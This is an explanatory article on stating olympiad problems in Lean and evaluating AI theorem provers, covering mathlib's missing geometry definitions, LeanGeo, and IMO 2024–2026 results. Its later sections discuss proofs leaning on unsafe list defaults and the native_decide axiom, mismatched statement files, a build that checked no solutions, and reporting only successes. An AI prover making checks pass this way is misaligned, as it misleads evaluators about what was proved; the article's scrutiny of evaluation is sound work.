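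DeepMind had no formal statement of this problem ready for its prover AlphaProof on the day it received the 2024 paper. Myers blamed a self-imposed rule that everything had to fit into a single theorem with no separate definitions. Under that rule, a function that the problem defines becomes an arbitrary function plus a hypothesis describing it, and a custom type such as "strategy" becomes a product of standard types with further hypotheses. Myers thought the problem was quite straightforward to state with definitions, and he recommended that anyone who needs a single theorem write the ordinary version first and then eliminate the definitions one by one. This is his diagnosis, not DeepMind's, but a second case fits it. *The formal-imo benchmark*, from Google, prefers the single-theorem style and has only a placeholder for IMO 2012 P3, a guessing game in which one player may lie. Wieser said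 its developers had decided a correct version wasn't worth the time, while Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, guessed that stating the problem with free use of definitions would take an hour or two.

Definitions that mathlib ought to have, however, go into mathlib first, as general lemmas do, so the gaps described below delay Myers's own collection. By April 2025 it had only five of the six problems from each year from 2020 to 2024.

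### What a geometry problem leaves unsaid

The geometry conventions grew out of his work on IMO 2019 P2. They spell out what a reader of the English takes for granted:

- A line or ray XY implies X ≠ Y, and an angle XYZ implies that X and Z both differ from Y.
- A triangle is nondegenerate, and a circle has a positive radius.
- "Between" means strictly between, but sides and segments include their endpoints unless that makes the problem false.
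- Lines that "meet at P" both contain P, though they could be the same line.

The assumption X ≠ Y appears once for each pair of points, but it is left out if, for example, both points are vertices of the same triangle.

When such a reference first occurs in the conclusion, the solver must prove the nondegeneracy. IMO 2025 P2 asks for a proof that a line is tangent to the circumcircle of triangle BEF, which the problem has not mentioned before. By Myers's rule, a solver must also prove that B, E and F are not collinear, because otherwise the circumcircle doesn't exist, though few contestants would write that down.

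### Lost words

Even a careful translator can drop a condition. IMO 2020 P5 concerns a deck of numbered cards in which the arithmetic mean of every pair is also the geometric mean of some collection of one or more cards. Myers noticed that the Compfiles version allowed a pair to be the same card twice and the collection to be empty. Neither slip changed the problem in substance. The mean of a card with itself is its own number, which is also the geometric mean of that card alone. For an empty collection, the formula "product to the power 1/k" gives the junk value 1, but two cards have mean 1 only if both show 1, and then either card alone has geometric mean 1. Myers called the two versions easily equivalent, and Renshaw corrected the statement.

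The Compfiles statement of IMO 2023 P1 also lost the word "composite" when someone added a solution. This would have changed the answer, because primes vacuously satisfy the condition on consecutive divisors. Renshaw thought the shorter problem was more elegant, but he restored the word.

Sometimes the English statement is already missing a necessary word. IMO 1971 P5 asks for a proof that, for every m, there is a finite set of points in which each point is at distance 1 from exactly m others. Renshaw pointed out in September 2025 that the version on the official IMO website is trivially true, since the empty set qualifies. Myers produced a scan of the original paper, which includes the word "non-empty", and traced the omission to a 1978 book or earlier. The same website gives cubes instead of squares in IMO 1981 P3. Its older papers are generally retyped and sometimes paraphrased, so Myers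 works from scans of the papers that contestants received and has asked former contestants for more.

A formal solution is the best check on a statement, but for combinatorics and geometry it can take far longer to write than the statement. As quicker checks, Myers suggests using lists of common mistakes and having several people compare the Lean and English versions word by word, in both directions.

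### Fourteen of thirty-two

IMOLean includes a list of the definitions that mathlib would need for clean statements of past problems. In the copy from January 2026, Myers marks 14 of the 32 geometry problems from 2006 to 2025 as "OK". The other 18 lack the following:

| Missing definition | IMO problems |
|---|---|
| Polygons, including parallelograms and convex quadrilaterals | 2007 P2, 2008 P6, 2014 P3, 2018 P6, 2020 P1, 2021 P4, 2022 P4 |
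| Angle bisectors | 2007 P2, 2007 P4, 2009 P4, 2016 P1, 2020 P1, 2023 P2 |
| Arcs | 2010 P2, 2017 P4, 2018 P1, 2023 P2 |
| Order of five points on a circle | 2015 P3, 2015 P4 |
| The part of a ray beyond a point | 2008 P6, 2021 P4 |
| Area of a triangle | 2007 P4 |
| Triangle formed by given lines | 2011 P6 |
| Right-angled triangle, right angle not specified | 2013 P3 |

The first three rows matter most because good definitions of polygons, bisectors and arcs would raise the number of problems marked "OK" from 14 to 25. Myers also lists 13 problems from the same years that belong to other subjects but have geometric content. Nine are "OK", and the other four need definitions of polygons or areas.

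"OK" applies only to the statement, and a solution may need many more lemmas, as IMO 2024 P4 did. A problem can also be stated without the proper definition by spelling the concept out. Myers was prepared to do this for IMO 2025 if the paper required it, though not for IMOLean, but noted that the new definitions of tangency made it unnecessary. The list may have changed, since Reservoir's *IMO* (2026), an entry in Lean's package index, shows a build of the repository from 27 August 2026.

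### Why the missing definitions are difficult

Two points on a circle determine two arcs, so "the arc AB" is ambiguous unless the problem specifies which one. IMO 2018 P1 specifies the minor arc, and IMO 2010 P2 names a third point on the arc. A definition has to support both methods, and "minor" has no meaning if A and B are the ends of a diameter. In 2021, in the thread with Kjos-Hanssen's angle calculation, Myers noted that the "angle at the centre" in the school theorem ranges from 0 to 2π, and that only the choice of arc determines whether it is θ or 2π − θ. Mathlib's unoriented angles range only from 0 to π.

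Areas are a problem because mathlib's points may lie in a space of any dimension. A triangle in three-dimensional space has volume 0, so its area has to come from a two-dimensional measure. Hausdorff measure is the natural candidate. In two dimensions, it is computed by covering a set with small pieces and adding up the squares of their diameters. But a disc of diameter d has area πd²/4, not d², so without a correcting constant a unit square has measure 4/π. Myers lists this normalization among the open issues.

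Angle bisectors are hard to define in general. Two crossing lines have two bisectors, at right angles to each other, and a problem usually refers to the one inside the triangle. A general definition would need the oriented faces that Myers had warned of in 2024, and in July 2025 he doubted that it would give the most convenient lemmas for plane problems. Mathlib has so far made more progress with lemmas than with a definition. By April 2026, its *Angle bisectors* had lemmas relating equal angles, including oriented angles, to equal distances from two lines.

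Polygons are the clearest example of how one ordinary word can cover many formal concepts. When Firsching (2024), in *Amsterdam*, wondered how difficult polyhedra would be to formalize, Myers asked whether the object is a solid region or only its boundary, whether a solid region includes its boundary, and whether the object can cross itself or be empty. The same questions apply to polygons. His own proposal avoids nearly all of them. It defines a polygon with n vertices as a list of n points and treats convexity, a boundary that doesn't cross itself and so on as separate properties, so each theorem can assume only what it needs.

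Joining the corners of a unit square in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) gives the square, and swapping the last two gives a bow tie with the same four vertices. The proposal allows both. To tell them apart, Myers offers a test for convexity, which requires that there are at least three vertices and that, for every edge, all the other vertices lie strictly on the same side of the line through it. The square passes, but the bow tie fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on opposite sides of the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

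In *How to define polygons (both convex and concave)?*, Cīrulis (2025) preferred to forbid crossing edges in the definition itself. Jovan Gerbscheid objected that defining a polygon as a list of vertices makes abc and bca different polygons. Myers replied that he wanted this, since in a problem about a convex pentagon ABCDE the first vertex is A, not B. In *Define convex quadrilateral*, a thread started by Wang (2025), Myers listed other tests for convexity and said that the library should prove them all equivalent. He was less sure how to define a weakly convex polygon, which may have a vertex in the middle of a side, without also admitting one that runs back and forth along a segment. Violeta Hernández thought the discussion mostly moot because few IMO problems need their convexity assumptions. Even if the solutions don't need them, a faithful statement still has to include them.

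A. M. Berns submitted the first polygon pull request in January 2026. Berns was interested in areas and, in the thread Buzzard (2026) opened, *Jordan curve / Smooth Jordan curve*, planned to assume the Jordan curve theorem, which mathlib had no proof of. By this theorem, a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Myers asked for a small pull request first, with the basic definition and a few separate properties, so that others could start building on it.

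Berns (2026), in *Polygons PR*, then defended defining area through the interior. Hernández pointed out that areas don't need the Jordan curve theorem, because the shoelace formula computes them from the coordinates of the vertices. The bow tie's edges enclose two triangles of area 1/4 each, so its interior has area 1/2, but the shoelace formula counts one triangle as positive and the other as negative and gives 0. Hernández suggested having both definitions, with a theorem that they agree, up to sign, for polygons that don't cross themselves. Berns liked this because it would make the shoelace formula a theorem.

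The IMO list needs less than this, because the three geometry problems in it that mention the interior of a polygon all concern convex polygons. A point is inside a convex polygon when it is on the inner side of every edge.

In April 2026 Mathlib's *Polygons* file already had the list of vertices and the edges. By June Mathlib also had separate conditions that neighbouring vertices differ and that no three consecutive vertices are collinear, as well as a conversion between three-vertex polygons and triangles. The polygon definition follows Myers's minimal design. The file does not yet define convexity, interiors or areas, so anyone stating a problem about a convex pentagon still has to write out the convexity condition.

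### LeanGeo

Another way to deal with the missing definitions is to give geometry its own foundations. *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by building on System E, a set of axioms modelled on Euclid's *Elements* that takes points, lines and circles as basic objects. LeanGeo has a separate axiom stating that points at distance 0 coincide, whereas in mathlib this is part of the definition of a metric space. The library adds 52 definitions, such as midpoint and radical axis, and 260 theorems. It can also use mathlib's results from other subjects, such as trigonometry in its proof of IMO 2001 P1, an inequality between angles.

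Proofs in LeanGeo still have to establish facts that are obvious from a diagram. One theorem about two intersecting circles and a line covers several arrangements, and its proof has to deal with them all. An automatic solver for logical formulas, cvc5, handles much of this reasoning. A tactic sends cvc5 the known facts, the axioms and the negation of the goal, and treats the goal as proved if the solver finds a contradiction.

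The benchmark has 122 problems, including every IMO geometry problem since 2000. A language model drafted the contest and textbook problems in Lean, and two experts corrected the drafts. The paper gives verified solutions to 43 of the 122 problems, only two of them from the IMO. Song and colleagues tested several general-purpose models on the benchmark in 2025. o4-mini solved the most problems with one attempt at each, 24 (19.67%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most with four attempts, 33 (27.05%).

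LeanGeo was well ahead of mathlib for stating problems in 2025. But its theorems are about its own points and circles, so they can't serve directly as lemmas in a proof of an IMOLean statement. A LeanGeo solution would also fail Myers's test for a valid proof, which allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

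## What formal statements change in tests of AI provers

In March 2025 Myers argued that formal proofs should be the "gold standard" for judging how well AIs prove theorems. The informal reasoning models of the time often guessed the right answer and then wrote a plausible argument with a fatal mistake in it. A marker can find such a mistake in a short olympiad solution, but it would be much harder to check a claimed ten-thousand-page solution to an unsolved problem by hand. Myers therefore concluded that an AI would have to verify its own work formally to contribute proofs to research.

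He also wanted all systems to face the same Lean version of each problem, written independently of their developers. Developers who write their own statements can privately try several versions until their system makes progress on one, a reason Buzzard gave in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread that Jiang (2025) opened shortly before the contest.

Formal entries are easy to mark once someone has approved the statement and the answer. For informal entries, Myers wanted the coordinators who had marked the contestants to apply the same mark schemes, which aren't public. He also wanted the AI to choose which of its attempts to submit, so that its developers couldn't pick the best of a hundred.

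### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

At IMO 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind (2024) together solved four of the six problems, reaching the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof found Lean proofs for P1, P2 and P6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4, the geometry problem.

People wrote AlphaProof's Lean statements by hand and left a blank for the answer. P1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. In the announcement thread, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser 2024), Jason Rute summarized a later talk about how the system found its answers. The language model Gemini proposed candidates, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Wrong candidates are often easy to refute. For example, "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. The correct answer is the even integers. The combined system therefore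 worked in standard mode, although it used DeepMind's own statements.

Its proofs looked strange to people. Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof for P2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The base case contains the whole argument, and the induction step is trivial. A human marker would have to puzzle over this, but the kernel checks it like any other proof.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 in 19 seconds, while Myers's Lean proof needed about 100 pull requests. But AlphaGeometry 2 worked in its own geometry language, and Myers classes its solution as informal because the program checks a diagram for facts such as which way an angle turns. A formal proof has to cover every arrangement of the points that the hypotheses allow, and a diagram shows only one. In IMO 2019 P2, for instance, the direction from P to Q can reverse, which a single diagram doesn't show. Myers's classification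 doesn't mean the solution to P4 was wrong, and contestants rely on diagrams too.

The language also can't express inequalities or a variable number of points. Myers saw this as a reason not to keep extending it. IMO 2020 P6 requires a line that separates a set of points while staying at least a certain distance from all of them, and is as much combinatorics as geometry. He suggested that AlphaProof could instead use AlphaGeometry for the geometric parts of a problem.

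### Six statements for IMO 2025

On 16 July 2025 Myers added Lean statements of all six IMO 2025 problems to IMOLean, including the geometry problem, P2. He wrote that if several AIs reported formal results without using a common version, they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". The common version didn't have to be his, as long as it followed conventions agreed in public beforehand.

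Two companies reported formal results, each using formal statements it had written itself. ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that Seed-Prover scored 30 points in three days, equivalent to a silver medal, with full marks on P2 to P5 and two points on P1. It completed the proof of P1 after further search. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, all except P6. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* pointed out that someone had to rewrite the questions to suit the models.

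Meiburg (2025) started the thread *Harmonic* about that company's results. In it, Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, told Myers that there were no official Lean statements because there was no official AI competition, and that the IMO would be the right body to organize one the following year. Myers answered that he had called for a common Lean version before the contest. He believed the organizers had been ready to provide one, because the Chief Coordinator had asked him about it at the start of the IMO. A few days later, the organizers concluded that all the AI groups wanted the problems only in English.

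Myers wrote in November that the groups attempting the problems in Lean either hadn't known of the offer or had preferred to write their own versions. Buzzard had emailed the organizers well before the contest to suggest an official translation, and they never got back to him. Both accounts may be right. Nobody seems to have publicized the offer in time for developers to plan around it.

### What Harmonic's proofs depended on

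Harmonic's statements already contained the answers, and Myers asked whether this meant easy mode. Achim replied that a separate system had proposed each answer and that the Lean prover received only the answer, not the reasoning. He had no more to share about how that system worked. Emily Riehl asked whether it had written whole statement files or only supplied answers for people to insert, but nobody answered in the thread. AlphaProof had already relied on another model for its answers. Without more detail about the system that proposed Harmonic's answers, outsiders could judge Aristotle as a prover but not the whole process from question to proof.

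IMO 2025 P4 concerns a sequence in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. Harmonic's statement took these divisors from a list by position with `[i]!`, an unsafe Lean operation. If the list is too short, the operation returns a default value and reports an error when run. For example, the proper divisors of 4 are 2 and 1, so looking up the third gives 0. The default shouldn't change the meaning of the problem, because every term must have at least three proper divisors. But Kim Morrison found that two steps in Harmonic's proofs relied on such defaults, and commented, "True, but ... not reassuring." Myers's version adds the first three entries of the list without the unsafe operation. His conventions didn't forbid the operation because it had never occurred to him that anyone would use it in a problem statement.

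Those two steps also used the tactic `native_decide`. Lean's `decide` tactic proves a fact by having the kernel run a computation. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the computation, runs it and brings in the result through an extra axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. The kernel doesn't repeat the computation, so anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the compiler. Niels Voss thought the axiom should count the same as `sorry` where someone might be trying to cheat.

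Meiburg counted 16 uses of the tactic, one in the proof of P3 and the rest in two proofs of P4. The facts involved were small, such as that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. The kernel can't compute that one directly because of the kind of recursion in mathlib's definition. Morrison reviewed the uses and thought they were correct.

Achim defended `native_decide` as a powerful tactic in which Harmonic rarely found errors, and said Harmonic could turn it off with little loss of performance. Myers does not count a proof that uses it as a formally verified solution, because the extra axiom prevents an external checker from accepting the exported proof and someone has to review it by hand. He accepts the tactic, like `sorry`, as a tool for intermediate stages. If Achim was right about performance, Harmonic could have followed Myers's rule with little loss and spared Morrison the review,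 though the rule can seem harsh when the doubtful step is a fact about the number 8.

The published repository had other problems. Bhavik Mehta found that the theorems in the statement files didn't match those in the solution files, and that the standard build command didn't check any of the solutions.

Justin Asher noted that Harmonic's proofs of P1 and P5 were 96,000 and 98,000 characters long, about twice the length of the longest human-written Lean solution to an IMO problem that he had found. Myers replied that he had written the two longest such solutions in mathlib's Archive and that the comparison was biased. He had shortened his proofs during review and moved the general lemmas into mathlib, while an AI has to prove any missing lemma inside its solution.

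### Two ways to write the same problem

In IMO 2025 P1, a line is sunny if it isn't parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given n ≥ 3, n distinct lines must together cover all points (a, b) with positive integer coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

For n = 3 there are six points, and three sunny lines cover them:

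| Line | Points covered | Coefficients (p, q, r) in px + qy + r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x − y = 0 | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
| x + 2y − 5 = 0 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 2, −5) |
| 2x + y − 5 = 0 | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (2, 1, −5) |

Myers wrote a geometric statement in Lean, which uses lines in the Euclidean plane and defines sunny by mathlib's notion of parallel lines. A numerical statement could instead represent each line by its coefficients and define it as sunny when p ≠ 0, q ≠ 0 and p ≠ q.

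The combinatorial idea is the same in both versions, but in the geometric one the solver must also prove that every line has such an equation and that parallelism becomes a condition on the coefficients. In the numerical version, the person who wrote the statement has already made that translation. Myers expected that a person formalizing a solution to his version would add lemmas to mathlib for geometric objects given by coordinates.

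In the numerical version, (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0) are different triples that represent the same line, so requiring n distinct triples doesn't guarantee n distinct lines. This mistake wouldn't change the answer to this problem, because fewer than n lines can't cover all the points, but the solver would be proving a slightly different theorem.

In Myers's thread, Ralph Furman wondered whether a version based on natural numbers would be easier to solve than one in the real plane. In April 2025, Myers had suggested that developers could test a system on both an independent statement and their own. The difference in results would show how much the wording helps. Comparing two systems on different wordings can't separate that effect from the difference between the systems.

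### A benchmark without geometry

In November 2025 DeepMind published a paper on AlphaProof's methods, along with the formal-imo benchmark, which was meant to include every past IMO problem outside geometry. According to Google's notes, some of the benchmark is new and some is adapted from miniF2F and mathlib's Archive. Each "determine" problem comes with its answer, specially marked. Some problems also have separate theorems for their parts, so that a system can earn partial credit. The notes list several ways to represent the plane, and the files use a mixture of them, so a single benchmark can contain both geometric and numerical wordings.

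Besides objecting to the placeholder for IMO 2012 P3, Myers questioned which problems the benchmark classed as geometry. It omits IMO 1995 P3, which asks when one can assign numbers to points so that the area of each triangle is the sum of the numbers at its corners. He thought this problem was no more geometric than others in the collection. He also asked whether Google would contribute its extra definitions to mathlib, fix mistakes and adapt the statements as mathlib gained new definitions.

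Wieser replied that the developers would correct mistakes and keep up with new Lean versions. They didn't plan to add geometry and were unlikely to work on making the statements more consistent or adopting new mathlib definitions. They would welcome such changes from others, though reviews might be slow.

The categories are partly a matter of convenience. Myers recalled that the problem selectors for IMO 2019 kept one shortlist problem under geometry for a while before moving it to combinatorics. A more recent example is P4 in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026), in which one player repeatedly cuts a paper triangle in two and the other discards a piece, until the remaining triangle has a particular angle. The problem asks for a winning strategy, but whether one exists depends on the triangles' angles.

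Leaving out geometry limits what a benchmark score can show. Since 2013, the IMO's selection procedure has ensured that P1, P2, P4 and P5 include a problem from each of the four subjects, so every contest has included geometry. Because formal-imo omits geometry, a system could solve all of its recent problems without attempting a geometry problem, though every contestant in those years faced at least one.

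Myers had explained in 2024 that benchmark writers and mathlib contributors are mostly different people, so the writers tend to publish the problems that are easy to state and mention mathlib's gaps in a paper. He would rather they added the missing definitions first. Missing lemmas worry him less, because an AI that is useful in research should be able to prove basic facts about a new definition. Rute replied that mathlib's maintainers should write benchmarks themselves, since researchers build systems to suit the benchmarks that exist.

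### Counting the failures

Myers asked Harmonic to commit to disclosing, if it solved an open problem with AI, which other problems the AI had tried and failed to solve. Andy Jiang thought this was a strange demand that would only make an achievement look less impressive, like asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they couldn't answer.

Myers replied that the success rate matters when a company's stated aim is mathematical superintelligence, and that publishing only successes creates publication bias. Using a lot of computing power on a few problems is also a different experiment from using a little on many. Jiang largely accepted the point about rates, but doubted that mathematicians had a comparable rate for unsolved problems. Myers suggested that mathematicians could compare the success rate with how often they or their PhD students had solved the problems they attempted,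 though he admitted that this would be inexact.

An IMO paper limits this kind of selection because everyone knows that it has six problems. Harmonic reported that it had failed to solve P6, and Achim posted the Lean statement when Myers asked for it. Lists of open problems have no standard length, so when OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October 2026, readers also needed to know how many its model had been given. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that it was about 4,000.

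### Perfect scores and what Lean still adds

Informal systems overtook the Lean provers at IMO 2025. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *openai claims imo gold medal*, describes a model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access, in two 4.5-hour sessions. DeepMind also reached gold-medal level, and a reply to Thaman (2025) in *gdm claims gold medal* noted that it did so without Lean. Both scored 35 out of 42.

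The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and gold required 29 points (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026). A week later, Chen (2026) reported a perfect score by RedNote, a Chinese company also known as Xiaohongshu, in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. AFP (July 2026) reported another by Huawei in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

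Myers's description of informal models in March 2025 therefore no longer fits the best systems, at least on olympiad problems. His argument about who checks the proofs has held up better. Myers didn't think any IMO 2025 coordinators had marked OpenAI's solutions. Jiang skimmed some of the solutions and found them quite clear, but one reader in Jiang's thread found them unreadable and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was, whereas readability doesn't affect the verdict on a Lean proof.

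The advantage grows with the number and length of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the October 2026 release of manuscripts, which included Lean versions of some of the proofs. About 45% of the papers had them, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on such an error, regardless of how many other manuscripts there were to check.

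A Lean proof doesn't show how much computing power an AI company used, whether people helped or whether anyone could reproduce the result. IMO President Gregor Dolinar said in 2025 that the IMO couldn't validate the companies' methods, including these points. A problem's difficulty in Lean can also differ from its difficulty for people. Axiom's AxiomProver used Lean to solve all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, eight of them by the end of the contest. Axiom (2026) found that some of the calculus was easy for humans but painstaking to formalize.

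It is unclear which systems, if any, produced Lean proofs at IMO 2026. The January 2026 copy of IMOLean predates the contest, so it can't show whether Myers has added that year's problems. The geometry problem, P2, would be a natural test of mathlib. It involves midpoints, points strictly inside triangles and a circumcenter, none of which is on Myers's list of missing definitions.

None of the AI results described here includes a proof of an IMO geometry problem from mathlib's own definitions. In November 2025, Myers knew of no group at that year's contest that had wanted to attempt geometry in Lean, and LeanGeo's solutions use separate axioms. The nearest case is a Putnam problem about circumcenters, which Axiom's system solved in Lean without a separate geometry engine, according to Axiom's account quoted in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026). The lack of an IMO example may therefore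 reflect what developers chose to attempt more than what their systems could do.
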